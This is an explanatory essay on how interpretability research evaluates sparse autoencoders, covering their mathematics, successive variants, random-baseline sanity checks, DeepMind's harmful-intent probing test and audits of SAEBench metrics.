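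*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a close reading of reviews for 182 ICLR 2025 submissions, selected because their reviewers discussed novelty at length. The reviewers tended to check authors' claims against earlier work instead of accepting them. This check applies in principle to both methods and findings, but a new technique may pass more easily because its equations visibly differ from those of older techniques, while a discovery about one language model can look like a repeat of one about another.

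### Rejected critiques and accepted ones

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, has published evidence for the complaint. His group tests claims about neural networks and often finds that they fail. In a blog post prompted by a rejection from ICML, he quotes reviewers who did not dispute the group's results but also wanted a solution. One ICML reviewer kept a negative recommendation because the paper offered no methods or suggestions for overcoming the problem it identified. An ICLR reviewer thought another paper would have been stronger with a remedy for the bias it described. Bowers says that all of his group's papers of this kind meet the same criticism, and that it is usually decisive.

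These quotations show that some reviewers treat a finding as incomplete until a method accompanies it, but not that most reviewers do. Bowers chose them to make a point, and some are more qualified than his summary. The ICML editor noted that the paper proposed no fix but added that one was "not necessary for acceptance", and asked for a more thorough investigation. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that a paper neither suggested a better model nor identified a fundamental failure, which implies that identifying one would have been enough. Bowers also quotes a similar request from a biology journal, so such requests aren't confined to machine learning conferences. His papers concern vision and models of human perception, not the internals of language models.

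The ICML paper seems to have been accepted at another conference within months. It was about whether disentangled models, which are supposed to represent properties such as shape and colour separately, can handle combinations they have never seen. Later that year, NeurIPS accepted a paper on the same topic from the same group. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such models fail because they misrepresent the new combination or because they represent it correctly but can't turn it into the right output.

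Papers rejected once and later accepted are not unusual at these conferences. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) estimates that if ICLR had repeated its 2023 review process with new reviewers, only about 56% of the accepted papers would have been accepted again. A paper in the top tenth for quality had an 87% chance of getting in, and about 14% of accepted papers came from the bottom half. With this much randomness, a researcher who submits ten good critiques can expect several rejections, each with a stated reason, even if the reviewers have no preference for methods.

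Conferences have also accepted prominent findings and critiques in interpretability. In 2023 ICLR published the analysis of how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John, although it solved no practical problem. In 2026 ICLR accepted Heap and colleagues' critique of SAE scores, and ICML accepted *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, another largely negative evaluation. The two 2026 papers challenged a popular method, however, and a careful but unsurprising study of one model might be harder to publish.

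Alice Rigg's list of interpretability submissions to ICLR 2025, with their reviewers' scores, gives a rough view of less famous papers. Neither new methods nor findings about models scored clearly higher. Among new SAE variants, one that routes activations through several smaller SAEs averaged 6.0, while one designed to align features averaged 3.0. Among papers about what models do, a study of the components that retrieve facts from long texts averaged 7.5, and a study of maze-solving models averaged 3.5. Rigg found the papers by skimming about 4,000 titles for keywords and does not give the final decisions, so the list can't be used to estimate acceptance rates.

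ICLR's public records would allow a better test. Researchers could label several years of interpretability submissions as methods, findings or applications without looking at the decisions, then compare acceptance rates among papers with similar soundness scores. Reliably detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take roughly 400 papers of each type, and there may not be that many application papers. The labels would also be contentious, because authors who expect reviewers to want methods have a reason to present findings as methods.

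## Reconstruction error and sparsity as measures of progress

Researchers who propose a new kind of SAE have to persuade reviewers that it improves on existing ones. Most do this by reporting reconstruction error and sparsity, which take little compute to measure and are easy for others to check. Judging whether these metrics measure progress in understanding models requires some of the mathematics of SAEs.

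### How an SAE works

An SAE processes one activation vector at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that many of these studies use, the vector has 2,304 entries. Call it x. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of latent values, f, and a decoder turns f back into x̂, an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned during training. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either inactive (zero) or active (positive). Each column of D is one latent's direction in activation space. If the "France" latent has the value 3, the decoder adds three times the France direction to the reconstruction.

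This design comes from Anthropic researchers, who published it in 2023. It is the baseline for Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and its training loss has two terms:

loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of all latent values)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes latent values towards zero, with a strength set by λ. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents directly, but that number changes only in whole steps, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. Researchers also have to fix the length of each column of D. Otherwise training could halve every latent value and double every column, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

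The L1 penalty pushes latent values below their correct values, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose an SAE has a single latent whose correct value is 1, and λ is also 1. The loss for a latent value of f is then (1 − f)² + f. This loss is 1 at the correct value, but it reaches its minimum of 0.75 when f is one half. Training therefore settles on half the correct value, even though the correct value would give a perfect reconstruction.

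Researchers score a trained SAE on sparsity and reconstruction error. The sparsity score, L0, is the average number of active latents per token. The reconstruction error is the mean squared error between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, usually divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Subtracting this normalised error from 1 gives the explained variance, so an SAE with a normalised error of 0.28 explains 72% of the variance.

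### What one percentage point means

A small squared error could still destroy something the model needs, so researchers also insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how well it predicts text. The measure is the model's own loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. They compare the loss with the SAE inserted to the normal loss and to the loss when they replace the layer's activations with zeros:

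loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose a model's loss is 2.5 normally, 12.5 when zeros replace the activations the SAE was trained on, and 2.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. Zeros add 10 to the loss and the reconstruction adds 0.3, so the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. A second SAE that brings the loss to 2.7 recovers 98%.

That one point matters because the rival SAE raises the model's loss by a third less. With the first SAE, the model typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability than usual, and with the rival about 18% less. But the gap in percentage points also depends on how much the zeros raise the loss. If they had raised it only to 4.5, the same two SAEs would have scored 85% and 90%.

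The score is also an average over all text. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the name of a capital city, and that the rival SAE loses whatever the model needs to produce those names, adding 10 to the loss each time. The average loss rises by only 0.01, which lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point. A researcher studying how the model retrieves capitals could choose the SAE that scores 98% and find it useless, when the one that scores 97% would have worked. The extra point is also no evidence that the latents are easier to understand or that the model uses anything resembling them.

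The percentage can make a poor reconstruction look good. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. It scored 98.2% when compared with replacing the activations with zeros. They pointed out that zeros do so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison, and they suggested measuring the computation needed to train a language model to the same loss. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation.

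Late in training, each further improvement in loss takes far more computation than the last, so a small increase in loss corresponds to a large cut in computation. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE lost 90% of what GPT-4 had learned. But a reader who sees only "98.2%" would probably conclude that little remains to explain, and wouldn't conclude that from "10%" alone.

### Comparing SAEs on a curve

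An SAE can always lower its error by using more latents. If one SAE recovers 97% with 50 active latents and another recovers 98% with 100, these results don't show which is better. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each type with different sparsity settings, plot each one's error against its L0, and join the points for each type into a curve. A variant is better if its curve has lower error at every level of sparsity.

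A fair comparison also needs similar resources. Gated SAEs, one of the 2024 variants, take up to 50% more computation to train, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the baseline SAEs 50% more latents. A larger dictionary makes low error easier to reach, so Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors between dictionaries of different sizes.

Many papers on SAE variants argue that a new method has lower reconstruction error than an existing one at the same sparsity. This claim is convenient for authors facing a deadline because they can test it without interpreting any latents.

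### Five variants and their evidence

Four of the best-known variants change how the encoder decides which latents are active. Suppose an SAE has four latents, and before that decision their values are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1 for the token "France" and 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the token "the". Different rules keep different values and set the rest to zero:

| Rule | Kept for "France" | Kept for "the" |
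|---|---|---|
| ReLU (baseline) | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Gated or JumpReLU, with every cut-off at 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.6 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.6, 0.3 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2, both tokens in one batch | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 0.6 |

Google DeepMind introduced gated SAEs in April 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the encoder both detects which latents should be active and estimates how strong they are. Only detection needs the L1 penalty, which distorts the estimates. They gave the encoder a gate that switches each latent on or off and a separate calculation of its strength, and applied the penalty only to the gate. The two calculations share most of their weights, so the encoder is equivalent to a baseline encoder with a separate cut-off for each latent. An on-off switch provides no useful gradient for training, so they penalised the values fed into the gate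 and added a loss term that trains those values to give a good reconstruction too.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on three language models with up to seven billion parameters. Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as the baseline to recover the same loss, and shrinkage disappeared. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from scored 342 latents as not interpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Latents from Gated SAEs scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded that these latents were at least comparable to the baseline's, but could not say whether they were more interpretable.

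OpenAI followed with **TopK SAEs** in June. The encoder keeps the k largest values for each token, so researchers can choose L0 directly and drop the L1 penalty, which leaves essentially the squared error as the training loss. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died, meaning they stopped activating during training and left part of the dictionary unused. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. In the SAE with 16 million latents, 7% were dead.

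On the curve of reconstruction error against L0, TopK beat the baseline and roughly equalled Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues also tested whether single latents could detect concepts from 61 labelled datasets, whether short text patterns could predict when a latent would activate, and whether removing one latent affected only a few of the model's outputs. Larger dictionaries generally did better on all three tests. Having more active latents made the text patterns less accurate but improved results on the other two tests. The best level of sparsity therefore depended on the SAE's intended use, and the curve doesn't show this dependence.

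In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the SAE sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The team also replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0 itself, which had seemed impossible to train. On a single token, moving a threshold slightly almost never changes which latents are active, so the penalty gives no slope to train on. Averaged over many tokens, though, a small move does change how often the latent is active, so the average has a slope. The team estimated this slope from the values within a narrow window around the threshold.

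"Jumping Ahead" tested JumpReLU sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at nine places in one model, Gemma 2 9B. At the same sparsity, their reconstructions were at least as accurate as those from TopK SAEs and more accurate than those from Gated SAEs. Five human raters gave similar scores to latents from all three types, but with only 135 ratings per type, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. An automated test on about 1,000 latents from each SAE found a small average advantage for JumpReLU over Gated SAEs, but scores varied far more among latents of the same type. The paper called JumpReLU "a mild improvement" and said it was unclear how well any of these measures tracked what makes an SAE useful.

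TopK SAEs use as many latents for "the" as for a rare name, which seems wasteful. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), which appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in December, introduced an SAE that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens. This makes k only the average number of latents per token, and some tokens activated a single latent while others activated more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule because, according to the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a token's latents would otherwise depend on the other tokens in the batch.

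Bussmann and colleagues evaluated BatchTopK by squared error and the language model's loss on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK beat TopK on both measures. It also reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU, but on Gemma it harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest of three settings. They did not assess whether people could understand the latents, and argued that the design was similar enough to TopK for interpretability to stay about the same. The paper is close to a pure example of what critics complain about, though it describes its evidence accurately. Because it is a short workshop paper, it doesn't show what main-conference reviewers would have accepted.

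Matryoshka SAEs, from March 2025, change the training loss to fix a fault that sparsity encourages. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for countries and another for France. Every mention of France should activate both. But training can use one fewer active latent by adding the country direction to the France latent and leaving the country latent inactive whenever France comes up. The country latent then means "countries except France", although its strongest examples will still look like countries in general. This fault, called absorption, lowers L0 without increasing the error, so it improves the usual scores.

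Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged the latents in nested groups. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The training loss adds up the errors of these reconstructions. Because the early latents have to reconstruct the activation without a later, specialised France latent, they have to cover countries in general, including France.

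With 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance and BatchTopK SAEs explained 72%. One test measured absorption, in which a latent for words beginning with a given letter fails to activate on some of those words. The absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs also did much better on two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts, though Chanin advises against using either test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. They took about 50% longer to train.

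Anyone who judged SAEs only by reconstruction error against sparsity would have rejected this variant. The paper introducing it treats the two-point loss as acceptable, and one of its authors had also worked on Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. This is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that researchers improve whatever the standard score rewards. The paper also shows that the score can be misleading, because the variant did better on absorption while reconstructing less accurately.

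Researchers continue to produce SAE variants. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two sparsity terms to TopK SAEs for image models, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) modifies BatchTopK SAEs.

### How good scores can mislead

In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one latent for every possible activation vector. Each token would activate exactly one latent, and the reconstruction would be perfect. No SAE could score better on reconstruction error or sparsity, but this dictionary would only list everything the model might compute, without explaining any of it.

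Bussmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which doubling the size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produced mostly latents for concepts that the smaller SAE already covered, with only about a third being new. Splitting "punctuation" into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks improves the reconstruction and sparsity scores, but it can leave the SAE with no latent for punctuation in general, which may be the concept the model uses.

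K-means clustering, a simpler method, also reconstructs activations surprisingly well. It sorts vectors into groups and represents each vector by the centre of its group, much like an SAE with one active latent. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, tried it over a weekend on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using as many clusters as the comparison SAEs had latents. The clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance, similar to the baseline SAEs but worse than the better variants, which often pass 90%.

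He had first reported an explained variance of up to 90%, but other researchers pointed out that he was calculating it differently from the source of his SAE figures. After correcting this, he considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. One of those who replied got about 87% for clusters on GPT-2, against 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents. So SAEs reconstruct better than clusters, but they use more active latents. The experiment still removes one argument for SAEs. A method that never adds directions together can reach an explained variance of 80%, so an SAE reaching that figure doesn't prove that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions.

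### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests the scores more systematically. Its first experiment uses artificial activations built from known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by summing about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so the settings matched the data exactly. A feature counted as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction.

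When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of 3,200 features had a close match. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

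A recovery rate of 7% to 9% is better than it sounds, because the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, while the rarest appeared in only about three activations per million. Under the frequencies the researchers chose, an SAE that found exactly the most common 8% of features would capture about 55% of all feature occurrences. The equal reconstruction scores are still a problem, because they did not reflect that TopK had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

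A test in the appendix gives the reconstruction score some support. The researchers ran the same four types on artificial data with correlated features, which are probably closer to those in real models. With 20 active latents, explained variance and average similarity to the true features gave the same order: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka. With 100 active latents, the order differed only for JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which were almost tied. A lower error at the same sparsity can therefore be a fair guide to which SAE is better, even where a low error doesn't show that an SAE is good. Matryoshka's last place is also a reason for caution about its absorption result, since a variant can fix one fault and still recover fewer features overall.

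The second experiment uses real language models, where nobody knows the true features. The researchers trained ordinary SAEs and compared them with three kinds that had random parts:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. Training sets only when each latent is active and how strongly.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move only a limited amount. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, must stay at 0.8 or above.
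- **Frozen encoder.** The patterns that activate each latent are random. Training sets only the thresholds and the directions.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on Gemma 2 2B. "Detection" is how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language, where guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

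| SAE | Explained variance | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent activates, were nearly the same for ordinary SAEs and soft-frozen baselines (0.90 and 0.88). The researchers conclude that the baselines match ordinary SAEs and that current scores can't be used to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

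"Match" overstates how well the partly random SAEs did. In the appendix, ordinary SAEs explained significantly more variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, across three layers in two models. They were significantly better at detection in 21 of the comparisons and at editing in 20. Explained variance separated the two kinds of SAE most reliably, so this experiment is weaker evidence against reconstruction error than against the tests researchers introduced to supplement it.

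The soft-frozen baseline, which comes closest to the ordinary SAEs, is also less random than it seems. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Soft-frozen latents could therefore have learned a lot about real features. The researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a new direction. Explained variance dropped to 0.69, but detection fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68, so this learning accounts for some of the result but probably not all of it.

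Another objection is that SAEs may represent a concept with a group of latents instead of a single one. The researchers therefore repeated the detection test with the best five latents, and ordinary SAEs beat the best baseline by 3% to 8%. The researchers describe their paper as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as "a verdict against SAEs". The results support that reading. Partly random SAEs get scores that authors have presented as evidence of discovery, so a paper needs to show how far its SAE's scores exceed theirs.

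### Google DeepMind's change of mind

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind is well placed to judge how useful the curves were. It developed Gated and JumpReLU SAEs in 2024 and released a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Nanda, who leads the team, also co-wrote the BatchTopK and Matryoshka papers.

The team then tried to use SAEs for a task that mattered outside interpretability, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the results in March 2025. The requests included some disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it might learn accidental features of the training prompts. The team expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to rely on the relevant concepts and work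 better on unfamiliar prompts.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. They also added harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

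In one check, the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Its AUC was only about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the SAEs they had trained further. The reconstructions had lost information about harmful intent, but the loss barely showed on familiar prompts. A score averaged over ordinary text would be even less likely to reveal it.

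The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove flaws in its data, which probably helped the ordinary probe. For example, one latent for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless examples contained questions. The ordinary probe was also so accurate that no method could have beaten it by much. And the model may not represent harmful intent simply, in which case even an ideal SAE might fail. Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They gave SAE research a lower priority because other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, compared probes under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data, and SAE probes won only rarely, according to Smith and colleagues' summary.

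In another case from the same report, a better SAE had a worse curve. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs tend to have some latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and are often hard to interpret. L0 doesn't show this because it is an average, so many rarely active latents can offset a few that are almost always active. The team added a penalty that falls mainly on the most frequent latents. This removed most of them but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. Average interpretability stayed the same or improved when the team gave frequent latents more weight in the average.

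Later in 2025, when explaining its change of strategy, Nanda's team judged that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024. It thought it would have progressed much faster if it had measured progress with concrete tasks instead of curves of reconstruction against sparsity. Some of the new SAEs had lower error, but the team did not know how to interpret that. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller error made possible or how small it needed to be. The team felt it had learned far more from tests such as the one on harmful intent.

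Three papers acknowledged the weakness of the scores before August 2024. The Gated paper called its metrics "only imperfect proxies", Gao and colleagues wrote that improving the curve was not the goal, and the JumpReLU paper asked for tests closer to practical use. The DeepMind team knew about the problem while working on the curves, so a warning in the limitations section was evidently not enough to change what it did next.

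However, the team reached its verdict in hindsight, and the architecture work may have been more useful than the team concluded. The test on harmful intent used SAEs with the team's JumpReLU design. If the team had run the test at the start of 2024 with baseline SAEs and got the same result, defenders of SAEs could reasonably have blamed shrinkage and waited for a better variant, but that argument was much harder to make by 2025.

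## Benchmarks and leaderboards as a remedy and as a new target

Nanda's team concluded in 2025 that it should have measured progress with concrete tasks. A benchmark is a fixed, publicly available set of such tasks with a scoring rule, so different groups can compare their methods on equal terms. Some benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of the results.

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to borrow this discipline from the rest of machine learning, where researchers moved from small tests such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They write that interpretability "lacks clear signals of success".

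The opposite worry is that a benchmark only gives authors another number to improve. It rests on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Low reconstruction error may be a fair sign of a good SAE while researchers are trying to build good SAEs. Once low error helps to get papers accepted, they will also find changes that lower the error without making the SAE better.

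Researchers had the same incentive to raise their scores on ImageNet, but people can check the label on a photograph, and labelling photographs correctly is close to what users of an image classifier want. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has to rely on proxy measures, and its value depends on how good those measures are.

### SAEBench

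The most widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained for the purpose. Two of the metrics, loss recovered and automated interpretability, were already standard. Others measure absorption, how well a few latents identify a named concept (sparse probing), and whether suppressing some latents removes a model's knowledge of hazardous biology without harming the rest of its knowledge. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact without changing related ones, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

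The remaining two are new and test whether an SAE separates concepts. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), a researcher trains a probe to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe learns both. She then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy the probe regains on balanced biographies. For targeted probe perturbation (TPP), she trains one probe per profession and removes the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is that probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss for the other probes.

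Matryoshka SAEs again reconstructed less accurately than most other types, but at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). As dictionaries grew, most types also got worse at separating concepts, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. This is good evidence for Orgad and colleagues' side, but the advantage often disappeared above 200 active latents per token, and the advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

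SAEBench has a public website where anyone can plot one metric against another, but no overall ranking. Karvonen and colleagues argue that any combined score would need arbitrary weights. The lack of a ranking offers some protection against Goodhart's law, because there is no single top position to compete for, but it also leaves authors free to choose which metrics to emphasise. Several metrics are measured at different settings, such as the number of latents removed, so one SAE can receive more than thirty scores, and an author whose variant leads on three of them can truthfully report only those.

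### How large a lead has to be

David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its evaluations in May 2026. One of them, sae-probes, is a larger version of sparse probing that was added to the suite after publication.

Most of the metrics involve random choices, such as which latents a language model is asked to describe. Karvonen and colleagues wanted every score to be reproducible. Fixing the random seed achieves that, but a score can still be high by chance. Chanin therefore ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the seed. He used the spread in scores to calculate how large the difference between two SAEs, each evaluated once, must be to be reliable at the usual 95% level.

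| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | about 0.04 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference (worked out here from the spread Chanin reports) is larger than the score itself.

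Suppose a researcher reports that her new variant scores 0.194 on SCR and the standard SAE scores 0.174. She ran the evaluation once on each. Chanin's five SCR scores had a standard deviation of 0.008. A difference between two scores varies more than either score alone, by a factor of √2, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Allowing for both:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × 0.008 ≈ 0.031

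The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which statisticians use for small samples. Two equally good SAEs would differ by more than 0.031 only 5% of the time, but they would differ by 0.02 or more, in either direction, about 15% of the time. Her lead of 0.02 therefore doesn't show that her SAE is better, or that the two are equal.

She could run the evaluation several times and average the scores. By Chanin's formula, three runs of each SAE lower the threshold to about 0.018, and five lower it to about 0.012. (The multiples printed in his paper are smaller, but they don't follow from the formula.) A lead of 0.02 that remained after averaging would count as a real difference between these two SAEs.

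Researchers usually try more than one design. Suppose a researcher trains ten variants, all exactly as good as the standard SAE, and reports the one with the best SCR score. On average, it will beat a single run of the standard SAE by about 0.012, and about one time in five it will lead by 0.02 or more. Goodhart's law can apply in this way even when no one cheats or misunderstands the metric.

### Whether the scores follow quality

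A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Some features occurred only when a more general one did, just as "France" implies "country". He used rank correlation to compare each metric's ranking of the SAEs with a ranking by how closely their directions matched the true features. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

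Sparse probing did reasonably well. With 16 latents, its correlation was between 0.49 and 0.87 for tasks involving features the SAEs had room to learn. On the easiest tasks, however, the scores barely separated fair SAEs from good ones, because almost every SAE scored above 0.99 even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its standard setting of ten latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR with ten latents. A researcher who kept improving that score would eventually move away from the perfect SAE.

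Chanin adds that SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 on other versions of the artificial data. This is weaker evidence, because each correlation was calculated from only five trained SAEs.

He next scored four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, at 27 points after the start of training on Gemma 2 2B. With 50 or more latents removed, SCR and TPP both fell during training for all four SAEs. With ten removed, SCR fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, while TPP rose for all four. Even a good metric could fall during training, because training mainly improves reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could get better at those while getting worse at keeping concepts apart, as happens with absorption. A falling score is therefore not the clear sign of a bad metric that Chanin takes it to be. The result for the perfect SAE is stronger evidence of a bad metric because it doesn't depend on any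 assumption about what training improves.

Without SCR and TPP, the case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it looked in 2025, but they still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, since it measures one specific fault, which Matryoshka SAEs were designed to fix.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Papers on new variants usually compare SAEs that differ in only one or two respects. Chanin imitated this with four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested groups the training used at each step. He trained each one three times from different random starting points and asked how much of the variation in each score came from the design, rather than from the starting point or when the score was measured.

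Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the four designs that were clearly larger than chance would produce. Four of the seven were basic measurements: mean squared error, two closely related measures, and the share of latents that ever activate. The other three were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes. For SCR with ten latents, a different design won in each of the three rounds of training. This would happen 38% of the time if all four designs were equally good, so the result is consistent with chance. Our researcher's averaged lead of 0.02 could therefore disappear if she trained both SAEs again.

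Chanin also checked whether the metrics agreed with each other. For the four very different SAEs in the training experiment, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For the four similar ones it was 0.08, which is almost no agreement. Some disagreement is expected because Karvonen and colleagues chose their metrics to measure different qualities. But the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, even though the two should measure nearly the same quality. Each average comes from only four SAEs, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

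Mean squared error separated SAEs most cleanly. The differences in error among the four very different SAEs were about 14 times as large as the fluctuations during training, compared with 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and less than 2 for automated interpretability. The four similar designs ranked in the same order by error in all three rounds of training. The error separates SAEs well because it averages over every number in every activation and doesn't require training a probe, choosing a small set of concepts or using a language model as a judge. It is also the quantity that SAE training directly reduces.

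That precision doesn't make it the right measure. In Chanin's experiment, the design with the fewest nested groups always had the lowest error, as one would expect, because each extra group further constrains the reconstruction. The error measured very accurately how much the nesting worsened reconstruction, but it did not measure the intended benefit, which is less absorption. An author who chose designs by mean squared error would therefore always remove the nesting.

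The steadier alternatives also miss some faults. Chanin took an ordinary SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active on the same text as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. The "France" latent, for example, might now add the direction for commas. Such an SAE is useless for reconstruction or steering, yet its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability did not change, because these metrics depend only on when latents are active. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. The two metrics that Chanin advises against can therefore detect a fault that the most reliable one misses.

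### Comparisons with methods that are not SAEs

SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Its authors acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, which they kept for variety. For sparse probing, they include a baseline that uses a single value from the raw activations. It identifies concepts with an accuracy of 0.65, and all the SAEs do better. This comparison is a fair test of whether SAEs isolate concepts, but an engineer who wants to detect a concept would use all the values at once.

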